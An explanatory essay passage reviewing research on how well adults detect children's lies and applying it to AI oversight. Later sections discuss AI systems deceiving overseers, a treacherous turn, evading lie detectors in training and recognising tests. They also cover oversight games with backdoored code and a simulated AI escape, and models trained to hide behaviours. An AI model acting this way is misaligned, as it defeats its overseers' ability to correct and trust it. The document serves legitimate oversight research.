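Adults did badly even with longer recordings, such as Edelstein and her colleagues' five-minute interviews and the still longer recordings from the mock courtroom. Their poor results therefore don't come only from short clips, though many of the 45 experiments showed them just a few seconds of yes-or-no answers, which seems an unfair test.

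Domagalski and colleagues also tested whether longer answers help. Some adults watched each child respond to open requests such as "tell me everything that happened", while others watched the same child answer closed questions such as "Did the airplane break?" Both versions lasted about two minutes, and the two groups were about equally accurate. The liars may have found the open questions easy because they could describe the games they had really played and leave out the broken toys. A child who has to invent a whole event can't do this. Yet the students who read complete interviews about injuries did little better than guessing, so a longer story is not enough on its own.

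Another objection is that the judges were nearly always strangers to the children. This probably matters less than one would expect, since parents did hardly better than chance with their own children, although that experiment was small. General experience as a parent may help a little. In the first experiment by Domagalski and colleagues, parents were 56% accurate and other adults 48%, but this advantage disappeared in the second experiment, which used the same four children and more adults, so it may have been due to chance.

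Average accuracy varied widely between experiments, from 32% to 68%. Gongola used a standard test of whether results differ only because different adults took part. The result was 616, when about 44 would be typical if that were the only reason. By the usual calculation, about 93% of the variation comes from something else. The type of lie and how researchers produced it do not seem to explain much of this variation.

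The small number of children in many experiments is probably part of the explanation. At least 13 of the 45 showed adults 16 children or fewer, and at least five showed five or fewer. Suppose again that the percentage of adults who believe a child varies between children with a standard deviation of 15 points. An experiment with four children could then easily score seven or eight points above or below the true average, however many adults took part. Some experiments also used recordings of the same children, so they are not 45 independent tests. The average of 54% is a reasonable summary of the research but a poor prediction of how adults will do with any particular group of children.

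The average could also be too high if experiments in which adults did badly went unpublished. Gongola calculates that it would take 1,515 missing experiments with no effect to make the overall result nonsignificant. Adults therefore probably have some skill, but the calculation is weaker evidence of how much. About 19 missing experiments averaging 50% would lower the unweighted average from 54.3% to 53%.

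The experiments are least informative about lies with serious consequences. Gongola found too few that compared high and low stakes to include the comparison in the analysis. Hartwig and Bond raise a related concern that in research on adults, liars usually run no risk that anyone will challenge the details or prove them wrong. A child with more to lose might be more nervous and easier to catch, but might also lie more carefully. The pupils at the harsh West African school lied often and well, which suggests that the second possibility is realistic.

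The closest evidence on stakes in Gongola's collection is mixed. Adults were better at detecting selfish lies, such as denying having peeked, than polite lies about a disappointing gift, especially when girls told them. But in an experiment by Saykaly and colleagues (2013), adults judged children's stories about stressful events less accurately than stories about non-stressful ones. Neither comparison tests stakes directly, because a child can look upset while truthfully describing a frightening event, and a child who lies about a gift has a different motive from one who lies to avoid trouble.

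Higher stakes would have to improve detection a great deal before an adult could safely accuse a child based on an impression. If one statement in ten is a lie, an adult who catches 90% of the lies and accuses only 10% of the truthful children will still be wrong in half of her accusations.

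## Methods that detect more than unaided judgment

Lying may change a child's behavior too little for an adult watching a video to notice, but a more careful method could still detect the change. Researchers have tried to measure children's faces and words more precisely than a viewer can. They have also changed the interview to increase the difference between how lying and truthful children behave.

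### What a computer finds in children's faces

Bruer, Zanette and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying liars through automatic decoding of children’s facial expressions*, tested whether software could identify which of 158 children aged four to nine were concealing that they had broken a toy. The other children had not broken one. The program classified 73% of the children correctly, regardless of their age or whether they had a history of maltreatment.

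The software scored the children's faces with the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible facial movements such as raising the eyebrows or dropping the jaw. Such programs typically go through a video frame by frame, estimate how strongly each movement appears, and combine the movements into scores for emotions. Researchers then give a machine-learning program these scores and tell it which children lied, and it calculates which combination of scores best separates the liars from the others. In this study, the liars showed more surprise and fear.

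Such a program needs testing on children whose recordings it did not learn from. One video yields many measurements, so with only 158 children a program can easily find a combination that fits them by coincidence and fails with anyone else. The usual safeguard is cross-validation, in which researchers train the program on some of the children, test it on the rest, and repeat this with different splits until every child has been in a test group. In each round, all the footage of one child has to stay together, in either the training group or the test group, or the program may learn to recognise the child instead of detecting the lie.

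Very small samples make this problem much worse. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes a program by Tsuchiya and colleagues that detected liars in remote job interviews with high accuracy, but with only four participants. The sample of 158 children is far better, but if the program in that study judged each child once, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 80%.

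The program may have detected fear and surprise caused by the accident rather than the lie, because all the liars had broken a toy and none of the truthful children had. A child who was about to confess might have looked just as frightened and surprised. This hardly matters to an adult who only wants to know whether a toy broke, but it matters a great deal if someone uses the program on a truthful child who is frightened for another reason, such as being interviewed by the police. Testing children who broke a toy and admitted it would help separate the two explanations.

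The 73% should also be compared with the accuracy of adults who watched the same children, because adults' 54% average comes from experiments with other children, and some groups of children are much easier to judge than others. In the experiment by Gadea and colleagues, unaided adults correctly judged 66.5% of children's true and invented stories, although they saw only four girls.

Even a method that improved on human judgment would raise many false alarms. Suppose the program is right about 73% of liars and 73% of truthful children, which gives a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.29 for adults. If 100 of 1,000 children are hiding something, it will flag 73 of them, along with 243 who are not. Only 23% of the children it flags will be hiding anything. A flag might be enough reason to talk to a child again, but it would be a poor reason to conclude that the child had lied.

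### Teaching people to look for surprise

Adults can learn to use one of these signs. Earlier computer analysis had shown that when an adult had asked children to lie about an event, they were more likely to look surprised at the first question about it. O'Connor, Bruer and colleagues therefore trained adults to look for surprise in very brief clips of children's faces. According to barnoldlaw's *ERT* (2025), a legal blog post that quotes the researchers' summary, the trained adults did better than chance, and a modified version of the training improved accuracy further in a second study.

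This result is more encouraging than what Hartwig and Bond found for training in general. One reason may be that the adults looked for a single sign at a particular moment, rather than watching for a list of signs throughout an interview.

The adults also called too many children liars in both studies. This is an understandable effect of the training, because adults looking for surprise will tend to find it, and truthful children may also look surprised when a stranger starts asking questions. If half the children were lying, greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the above-chance accuracy, but it does mean that trained adults wrongly disbelieve more truthful children.

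Some evidence of facial differences also comes from recordings of children trying to deceive an animated character in a game, either alone or with other children present. In *A perceptual and behavioral analysis of facial cues to deception*, Vieira Da Fonseca Serras Pereira, de Lange and colleagues found that the deceivers' expressions differed from those of truthful children. But the differences may depend on the kind of lie. In *Automated decoding of facial expressions reveals marked differences in children*, Brunet, Lee and colleagues (2015) compared antisocial lies with prosocial ones, which children tell for someone else's benefit, and found that children's faces differed markedly between the two. A program trained on children hiding a broken toy may therefore be of little use for detecting a polite lie about a present.

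### Scoring the content of an account

In criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), a trained analyst reads a transcript of what the child said and scores it against a list of criteria, which Steller and Köhnken set out in 1989. The analyst concentrates on the words and ignores the child's face. The method is based on the idea that an account of a remembered event differs in kind from an invented account.

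Some of the criteria concern the whole account, such as whether it makes sense and how much detail it contains. Others concern particular contents, such as quoted conversation, an unexpected complication or an odd detail that the story does not need. The analyst also gives credit when the child corrects herself or admits forgetting something, because a liar may avoid doing so for fear of seeming unsure. *Look this way*, by Lawrence, Akehurst and colleagues, lists the amount of detail among the best-supported criteria for telling truthful children from lying ones.

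All these features are evidence that the child is telling the truth. A low score means that the account lacks them, which can happen because the child invented the story or because a truthful child said little. Deeb, Vrij and Evans (2023) point out in *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* that most of the verbal signs researchers have tested indicate truthfulness, although investigators find it easier to look for something that is present than for something that is missing.

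CBCA did very well in a series of experiments reported in *The Willingness of Children to Lie and the Assessment of Credibility* (Tye, Amato and colleagues, 1999). Some children saw a research assistant steal a textbook, and 81% of them later accused the assistant. In a second group, who had not seen the theft, 69% made the same accusation after someone close to them prompted it. A third group saw someone close to them steal the book, and 56% blamed the assistant at that person's request. The researchers therefore had true and false accusations about the same act.

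Experts who applied CBCA to these statements classified 89% correctly, and lay adults did significantly worse. If the experts were equally accurate with true and false statements, their d′ was about 2.5. Disbelieving any three- or four-year-old who names the hidden toy gives roughly the same d′, but CBCA can also be used when there is no hidden toy to ask about. With 100 lies among 1,000 statements, such experts would classify 188 statements as lies, and 99 of those would be true.

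The lay adults lacked both the experts' training and their method, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the criteria. The method also seems hard to teach. Tye and colleagues found that brief expert testimony about it did not help mock jurors judge the children's statements. Wyman (2014), in *Using the Assessment Criteria Indicative of Deception (ACID) to detect deception*, reports an experiment in which Akehurst and colleagues gave 58 police officers, social workers and students four hours of training in content criteria. None of the groups improved, and the police officers became less accurate. Expertise may require much more than four hours of practice, or the criteria may work less well than the 89% suggests.

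Young children are likely to be the hardest to judge in this way, because even their true accounts tend to be short. An analyst who expected as much detail from a six-year-old as from a twelve-year-old would doubt too many of the younger children. Counting details may also fail with older children, as it did in Warren and colleagues' 2012 interviews about injuries. CBCA assesses more than the number of details, but that result suggests that one of its best-supported criteria is not always useful.

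Wyman tested a related method called Assessment Criteria Indicative of Deception (ACID), which combines an interview with an analysis of the answers. It assumes that truthful people feel free to add details when the interviewer asks again, while liars hold back to avoid mistakes. An adult asked some children to falsely deny a crime and others to falsely accuse someone, and 56% of them lied.

The method distinguished truthful children from liars when the lie was a false denial, because the truthful children became more willing to discuss the crime as the interview went on. It did not work for false accusations. The result for denials may also be of limited use, since the truthful children in that comparison seem to have been describing a crime that really happened, whereas an adult who hears a denial usually needs to know whether it is true.

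### Programs that analyse children's language

Ardulov, Durante and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying truthful language in child interviews*, applied several machine-learning methods to the speech of children, some of whom an adult had asked to deceive an interviewer. The programs used the children's vocabulary and psycholinguistic norms, which are ratings of words on qualities such as concreteness, and detected truthful statements better than human adults did when the children were answering directed questions.

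Deeb and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Dykstra, Lyon and Evans compared truthful children with children whom an adult had coached to conceal wrongdoing. The liars said "we" and similar words more often, used more words about thinking, and spoke in simpler sentences. Maltreated children used fewer words and more emotional language than other children, but the signs of lying were the same in both groups. This matters in abuse investigations, because a program that counted the effects of maltreatment as signs of lying would be most likely to misclassify the children who most needed help as liars.

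These results have the same weakness as the face program's if the liars and truthful children had different experiences before the interview. A child who has just helped break a toy may talk differently about the whole visit, whether or not she lies about the toy. A program trained on such interviews could learn the words children use about one kind of incident and then fail when a child lies about something else.

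### What open and closed questions do

Open questions did not help adults detect the children's lies in the experiments by Domagalski and colleagues, even in the second experiment, where the adults knew that two of the four children were lying. This is surprising, because one would expect children to give more away when they have to tell a story than when they can answer "no".

The instructions in the second experiment implied that adults should pick out two liars, but only 47% did, and they were no more accurate than the rest. Open questions made truthful children seem slightly more credible in that experiment, without doing the same for liars. In the first experiment, this effect fell just short of significance.

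Questions can also get children to tell the truth, which removes the need to detect a lie. Domagalski and colleagues describe interviews by Quas, Stolzenberg and Lyon with children aged four to seven about a broken toy. Fewer than half of the children told the interviewer about it when she asked open questions, but 80% did when she asked closed questions that mentioned something bad happening. But children often answer closed questions they do not understand, so a "yes" is not always a reliable confession.

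### Telling adults what might have happened

Open questions may become more useful once the adult knows what a lying child would leave out. In *Beyond 50%*, O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues (2024) showed 400 adults interviews with children who were either truthful or concealing something they and an adult had done wrong. Some saw the full interview without any background. The others first learned what might have happened and how an adult might have coached the child, then saw the full interview, only the open questions, or only the closed ones.

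The background information made adults more accurate overall and better at catching lies, and it helped most with the open questions. This fits the results of Domagalski and colleagues, in whose study children who lied could fill their answers with games they had really played. An adult who knows how a child might have been told to cover up an incident can notice that the child avoids one part of the visit.

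The adults with background information were also biased towards judging that children were lying. In a second study, O'Connor and colleagues gave 100 adults a simpler description of the possible coaching along with the full interview. This removed the bias. Accuracy fell slightly but stayed well above chance. In practice, an investigator may not know what a parent told a child to say, and a wrong guess about the coaching could make a truthful child's account look rehearsed.

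### Making it harder to lie

Another approach is to give the child a second task while they answer questions. If lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, the extra task should cause liars more trouble. This general approach is known mostly from research on adults. Lawrence and colleagues cite a review of experiments that used it, in which judges' accuracy rose from 57% to 67% for true statements and from 47% to 67% for lies, an increase in d′ from about 0.1 to 0.9.

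Lawrence and colleagues tried this method with 85 children aged 8 to 11 at four British primary schools. Of these, 39 described a school event they had taken part in, such as a sports day or a concert, and 46 pretended to have taken part in one. The interviewer had a teddy bear on her lap, and some of the children were told to look at her face or the bear's as much as they could.

| Instruction | Children | Time looking at interviewer's face | Time looking at bear's face | Did truthful children give more details than liars? |
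|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the interviewer | 28 | 56% | 5% | Yes (d = 0.92) |
| Look at the bear | 29 | 32% | 17% | Yes (d = 0.83) |
| None | 28 | 29% | 5% | No significant difference |

Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, after adjusting for how long the children spoke. Both differences are large, but each comes from fewer than 30 children, and the children told to look at the bear barely looked at it.

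The results do not support the theory behind the method. Liars gave about as much detail with an instruction as without one. Truthful children gave more detail when they had to look at the interviewer, perhaps because her face encouraged them to keep talking. The extra task therefore seems to have helped truthful children instead of hindering liars.

Liars also looked at the interviewer for more of the interview than truthful children did (46% compared with 35%). Adults who expect liars to look away would have been wrong about these children.

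In a second experiment, 192 adults each judged ten of the children's reports. They could tell true reports from false ones when the children had been told to look at the interviewer, but not when the children had been told to look at the bear. Adults did better if they knew that truthful children tend to give more details. This advice is easy to give, but the researchers already knew from the first experiment that it suited many of these children. It might mislead adults who apply it to a shy child or one who has rehearsed a long story.

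Asking a child to tell a story backwards may make lying more directly difficult, because a liar has to reorder the story while inventing it. Lawrence and colleagues report that Saykaly and colleagues (2016) asked children to do this after they had falsely claimed or denied playing with a toy. Liars found it harder to maintain their reports than truthful children did. An adult would still have to recognise this difference in the children's answers.

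### Unexpected questions and undisclosed evidence

Unexpected questions can expose a liar who has prepared only for obvious ones. Lawrence and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2010) with children aged 10 to 12, in which liars were more likely than truthful children to answer unexpected questions about an event. A liar may worry that "I don't know" will sound suspicious, while a truthful child can easily admit that she did not notice something.

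The question about the hidden toy is similar, except that the child denies an experience instead of inventing one. In both cases the liar gives an answer that an honest child often would not have, so an adult who treats hesitation as a sign of lying would suspect the wrong children.

Unexpected questions do not always help to detect lies. Deeb and colleagues summarise experiments by Tache and colleagues in which people from different cultures in the UK answered expected and unexpected questions about a planned trip. Their answers differed between cultures but not between liars and truthful people. These experiments were not specifically about children.

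An interviewer can also create an opportunity by withholding what she knows. If the mother in the story about the half-eaten apple had asked who left an apple in her bed, Tom's denial would have revealed nothing. The method requires evidence that the child does not know about, so it cannot help when the only evidence is the child's own account.

### Which gains hold up with new children

Several of these improvements appeared in more than one study, but testing a second group of viewers is a weaker check than testing a second group of children. O'Connor and colleagues' 100 additional adults make it less likely that background information helped only the first 400, but they don't show whether it would help with children who lie about something else. The lay judgments and expert analysis by Tye and colleagues both used statements from one staged theft, so they are not independent confirmations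 of the 89%.

The question about the hidden toy has much better support, since it exposed many liars in several groups of children, from toddlers to seven-year-olds. Facial differences have also appeared in more than one setting, but that is weaker evidence than showing that the same program is 73% accurate with new children without further training. The gaze instruction has the least support, and Lawrence and colleagues call for a replication with a larger sample.

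Many of the newer results also come from overlapping research teams. Thomas Lyon co-wrote the studies of the face program, surprise training, children's language, question types and background information, and much of this work concerns children who conceal what happened with an adult. Other teams would need to try the same programs and training with children who deny a theft or invent a museum visit. If accuracy fell to about 50% with those children, the methods would be detecting the effects of a particular staged incident rather than lying in general.

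## The argument from children's lies to AI oversight

One might hope to keep an AI system honest by making sure that its overseer, whether a person or another AI system, is always the more capable of the two. The experiments with children give a reason to doubt that this would be enough:

1. Adults far exceed young children in general ability, such as knowledge, reasoning and planning.
2. Adults who rely on their own judgment miss about half of children's lies, and they also call more than a third of truthful children liars.
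3. If greater general ability gave a judge the power to detect deception, adults would catch most of these lies and would rarely accuse a truthful child.
4. Greater general ability therefore does not, by itself, give an overseer the power to detect deception.

The false accusations in premise 2 matter as much as the missed lies. An overseer who caught 47.5% of lies but accused only 1% of truthful speakers would have a d′ of about 2.3. If the overseer's errors were independent, an AI system that told ten lies would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding accusation on all ten. Adults, by contrast, accuse so many truthful children that a child who makes ten statements will probably be accused at least once, whether she lies every time or never.

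Step 4 is a weak conclusion because it only denies a general rule. One clear exception is enough to support it, whether or not AI systems resemble children. A much stronger conclusion would be that overseers will fail to notice when weaker AI systems deceive them. That is a prediction about AI systems, so it depends on how closely their situation matches that of the children.

### How much ability helps a judge

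Adults detect lies with an average accuracy of about 54%, whether the speaker is a child or another adult. If a wide gap in ability made lies easy to detect, they should do much better with children.

Another test is whether more intelligent judges do better. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, Law and colleagues gave 123 English-speaking students tests of reasoning, vocabulary and general knowledge, and had them judge 12 recordings of people speaking German. None of the test scores predicted accuracy after correction for the number of comparisons. But the students could not understand the words, so they had little to reason about. Their accuracy scores were also so unreliable that the study could have missed even a fairly strong relationship with intelligence. The comparison between children and adults is better evidence for the weak conclusion.

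One could object that the experiments stop adults from using their abilities, because the judges cannot question the child or check the story. This is a good objection to the strong conclusion, because overseers can question an AI system and check what it says. It does not affect the weak conclusion, which concerns ability by itself.

### Other uses of the comparison

*Why do so many think deception in AI is important?*, a question on an online forum, compares AI systems with children but reaches the opposite conclusion. The questioner expects smarter humans to catch a less intelligent AI's deceptive tactics, and finds a five-year-old's attempt to lie sad or cute rather than alarming. The experiments contradict this picture of five-year-olds. The mistake is easy to make because adults seldom learn about the lies they miss. In Live Science's *Adults Usually Can't Catch Kids in a Lie*, Gongola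 suggests that people may assume children are poor liars or adults are good at detecting lies.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a more developed argument for optimism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. According to LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, Goertzel replied in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly gets complicated. Others have used the term "sordid stumble" for the resulting scenario, in which an AI with bad values gives itself away before it learns to lie well.

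The experiments with children support part of Goertzel's argument. Most toddlers who denied peeking gave themselves away by naming the toy, but only after the experimenter asked what it was. A child who says "no" once and never faces another question has no complicated story to maintain. The argument is therefore most convincing when overseers keep asking questions.

Stuart Armstrong and a co-author doubt that there will be a clumsy first lie. They imagine a company that trains a system to choose news stories that readers will label "unbiased". The readers have biases of their own, so the system learns to pick stories that seem unbiased to each of them, and later to change their views so that they give the label more often. Such a system misleads people from the start without deciding to lie, and it need not make any statement it knows to be false, so research on children's lies offers little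 help in catching it.

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some want only the child's approval, and some plan to use the company for their own ends. The child would have trouble telling them apart, because all of them can do well in an interview or a trial period. Cotra's analogy is about AI systems that are more capable than the people training them. The argument from children's lies is about what should be an easier case, where the overseer is more capable, and it suggests that the problem would remain.

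### The limit set by what a statement contains

If children who peeked and children who did not all answer "no" in exactly the same way, the answer gives no evidence about whether a child peeked. A judge who thought beforehand that there was a 60% chance the child had peeked should still think so afterwards. A more intelligent judge would do no better, so a bare denial can protect a weak liar even from a very strong judge.

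Real children behave slightly differently when they lie than when they tell the truth. These differences limit the d′ that any judge can reach from the statement alone. Hartwig and Bond's analysis suggests that adults' accuracy is low mainly because the signs are weak, though it covers only the signs that researchers had measured. The program that classified 73% of children from their faces suggests that recordings may contain signs that adults miss. A judge with better perception might therefore do better than adults, but nobody knows by how much.

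A judge's ability is more useful when the speaker says more, because a knowledgeable judge can notice contradictions and check claims. Suppose an AI system reports that it has tested a computer program and found no faults. An overseer who reads only that sentence has about as much evidence as an adult who hears a child say "no". If the overseer asks for the test results and knows what they should look like, a false report becomes much harder to maintain.

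### Adding more overseers

Averaging several judges' ratings of how deceptive a statement seems might make up for the weakness of individual judges. A single adult judging children has an average d′ of 0.29. If the judges' errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and *n* judges together have a d′ of 0.29 × √*n*. Reaching a d′ of 3 would then take about 107 judges.

If the errors are correlated, part of each error remains however many judges there are. When every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes:

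d′ of the group = 0.29 × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

The table compares independent errors with errors that correlate at 0.25. The accuracy shown is the highest an unbiased group could achieve with equal numbers of lies and truths.

| Judges | d′, independent errors | Accuracy | d′, correlated errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 56% | 0.29 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.41 | 58% |
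| 10 | 0.92 | 68% | 0.51 | 60% |
| 107 | 3.00 | 93% | 0.57 | 61% |

When judges' errors are correlated, adding more judges cannot raise d′ above about 0.58. Going from ten judges to 107 improves accuracy by only about one percentage point.

A correlation of 0.25 is realistic, at least for adult speakers. Law and colleagues found that judges agreed strongly about which speakers seemed honest, with the average judgment of a speaker having a reliability of .94 across 123 student judges and .97 across 117 German-speaking judges. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.11 to 0.22 between two judges' yes-or-no answers, and the impressions behind those answers would correlate more strongly, at roughly 0.18 to 0.33.

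Groups may detect lies better by discussing what they saw than by averaging their members' judgments. Klein and Epley (2015), in *Group discussion improves lie detection*, found that groups distinguished lies from truths better than individuals did, for both white lies and high-stakes lies. The abstract attributes the gain to the discussion itself rather than to pooling individual opinions. One member may point out something the others missed, which an average of their first impressions would not include. According to Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*, individuals caught at most 54% of the lies on average, while groups of three that discussed each video caught up to 62%, which still left more than a third undetected.

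Copies of a single AI model would probably make the same mistakes more often than a group of people would, so using 100 copies as overseers might add very little over using one. Giving overseers different evidence would probably help more, for example by having one question the system while another checks its records.

### What overseers of AI can do

Overseers can keep a complete record of what an AI system writes and does on a computer. If the system claims to have run a test, they can look up whether it did. The record helps only if somebody checks it, and it may not show why the system did something.

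Overseers can also rerun a situation. A child who has answered a question once will remember it, but overseers can restart an AI system so that it has no memory of the first attempt. They can then change one detail, such as whether a lie would earn a reward, and see whether the answer changes.

Planting cases with known answers gives overseers feedback that parents lack. They can find out how many lies they miss and improve their methods before relying on those methods. However, Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that it is hard to establish whether a model intends to deceive. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions. An overseer who does well on such cases may do badly when a model deceives without being told to.

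Inspecting a system's internal states could reveal lies that can't be detected from its statements alone. *Truthful AI* (2021) compared this to using a brain scan instead of body language, and proposed looking for a mismatch between what a system states and what it believes. This method would not catch false statements that the system believes.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how an overseer could ask a system whether it had been open with the user, write "yes" as its answer so that it could not choose a safer reply, and then check whether its internal state indicates that the answer is a lie. It is not yet clear whether this is practical. The AI company Anthropic also points out that a lie detector assesses only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

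### Where AI systems may be harder to judge

An AI system that communicates in writing has no face or voice for overseers to judge. The lack of a face probably matters less than it seems, since unaided adults learn little from faces. The lack of a voice may matter more, because Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies they can hear more accurately than lies they can only see.

A more serious difference is that developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, and a convincing false answer can earn a better rating than an honest admission of failure. Correcting the lies that people catch may not solve this, because, as Cotra notes, it could produce either an honest system or one that hides its lies better.

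Suppose a system tells 50 clumsy lies and 50 smooth ones, and an overseer catches 80% of the clumsy lies and 15% of the smooth ones, or about 48 in total. If training replaces the clumsy lies with honest answers, she catches about eight of the 50 lies that remain. If training replaces them with smooth lies, she catches 15 of 100. In both cases she catches far fewer lies than before, and she may wrongly conclude that the system has become honest.

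*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines when using a lie detector in training makes AI models honest and when it teaches them to evade the detector. A forum post, *alignment ideas inspired by human virtue development*, compares the risk of evasion to punishing children for lying, which can just teach them to lie better. The pupils at the harsh West African school may be an example of this.

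Unlike children in a peeking experiment, who do not know about the hidden camera, an AI system may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI warns that this could distort the results of its tests for deception. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, suggested that models may be getting better at recognising tests faster than researchers are improving the tests. If a system recognises planted cases as tests, its responses show how it behaves when it expects someone to check, which is when a deceptive system has most reason to be honest.

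An AI system can also be weaker than its overseer in general but stronger in one field. An eight-year-old who translates for her parents at a school meeting can misreport what the teacher said, even though her parents know far more than she does about almost everything else. Similarly, an overseer may be unable to check a system's work in the field where the system is stronger.

### Whether the overseer is still stronger

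The argument assumes that the overseer is more capable than the system it oversees. This is still true when a leading AI model checks the work of a much smaller one, but it is less and less true when people do the checking. The most capable AI systems outperform most people in parts of mathematics and programming, and they can produce work faster than anyone can read it.

The forum question about deception suggests that an AI more intelligent than humans would have little need to lie, because it could take what it wanted more directly. That may be true of an AI people could not stop. An AI that is ahead of people in one field but still needs their permission to act has more reason to deceive them, and its knowledge of that field may help it do so.

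Ability adds little to detecting lies, and losing the advantage makes no difference when the only evidence is a bare "no". But the methods that work depend on what the overseer knows. The question about the hidden toy works only because the adult knows what the toy is. An overseer who cannot follow a mathematical proof will not know which question would expose a gap in it. She could have a stronger AI model ask for her, but she would then need some way to tell whether that model was being honest.

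## Measured detection of deception by AI systems

With AI systems, researchers can give the same task to weaker and stronger overseers, or keep the overseer the same and change its evidence. This comes close to varying an overseer's general ability to see whether it catches more lies, which nobody can do with an adult judging a child.

### Games between weaker and stronger models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side, called the Houdini, tries to get past an overseer, called the Guard. Models took both roles, so the games included strong Guards against weak Houdinis as well as the reverse.

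In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard decides which is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working program so that it gives a wrong answer for one chosen input, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides who won.

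Engels and colleagues scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game, and the Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points raises it to 64%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

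They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. If general ability helps overseers, more capable models should have higher ratings as Guards.

| Game | Does a more capable Guard do better? | Does a more capable Houdini do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Yes | Yes, but it gains less than the Guard |
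| Debate | Yes, on three of four sets of questions | No |
| Backdoor Code | Slightly | Yes, much better |
| Wargames | Yes | Hardly |

General ability usually helped the Guards, who had arguments, votes or computer code to reason about. An adult who hears a child say "no" has almost nothing to reason about, so this finding need not conflict with the results on children's lies. In Debate and Wargames, a more capable Houdini was no harder to beat, just as adults are no better at judging children than at judging other adults.

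The Houdinis' large gain in Backdoor Code came from stronger models more often producing a backdoor that worked at all. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than those written by weaker models, so the gain does not mean that stronger models were better at deceiving.

Backdoor Code also has a weakness as a test of detection. Every program the Guard inspects contains a backdoor, so a Guard that called all code suspicious would always win. Mafia and Debate are better in this respect because the Guard has to choose between players or answers, and a wrong accusation counts against it.

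### Whether a stronger overseer keeps improving

Engels and colleagues expected that greater ability would stop helping at some point. For example, a player who never loses at noughts and crosses can't do better by becoming more intelligent. They found this plateau in a simple counting game, in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins. The strongest models had worked out the best strategy, so further ability made no difference.

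They do not report a similar plateau for strong Guards in the four oversight games. However, their models spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, and the best was an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. A plateau could easily lie beyond that range. Adults may already have reached a plateau when they judge a child's bare denial.

The best-known figures from this work concern the opposite case, where the overseer is weaker. Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed for a system 400 points more capable than the first trusted overseer. They allowed intermediate steps, in which the overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly better than chance, because a judge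 who picks an answer at random is right half the time.

These four percentages are projections for a gap of 400 points, which is wider than any between the models in the study. They suggest that losing the advantage in ability could seriously weaken oversight, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

### Searching a model for a hidden behavior

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) kept the overseer the same and varied its tools. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being loyal to a particular country, and then trained the models not to admit to the behavior.

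The overseer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer and generally more capable model. It investigated each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did this 16 times for each model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set.

| What the overseer could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
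| Conversation, plus summaries from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers whose opening words the overseer had fixed | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus an attempt to make the model honest by altering its internal activity | 22.3% |

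With conversation alone, the more capable model failed in nearly two thirds of its runs, even with ten guesses per run. This setup is probably the closest parallel to an adult questioning a child, and the result supports the conclusion that an advantage in ability is not enough. The three best methods raised the success rate by 16 to 23 percentage points without any change in the overseer's ability.

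The three techniques worked only when another AI model helped write a wide variety of prompts. When the overseer had to write the prompts itself, the techniques succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than conversation. Having access to a technique therefore matters less than using it well, just as a second question in a peeking experiment helps only if the adult chooses it well.

Access to the models' internal activity helped only a little. Five tools for examining or altering this activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. For models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that helped with easy models often made the overseer worse at investigating difficult ones.

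They give three reasons why useful evidence may not help the overseer. The overseer may use the tool too little, fail to separate relevant results from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion from the relevant results. A more capable overseer might do better on all three, so ability could still matter a great deal once the evidence is available.

Success rates varied widely with the model and the type of behavior. The most successful method found the hidden behavior in over 80% of runs with models that had learned from documents, but it offered little or no advantage with models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. In ordinary conversation, the overseer identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. An overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an investigation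 will find a particular problem.

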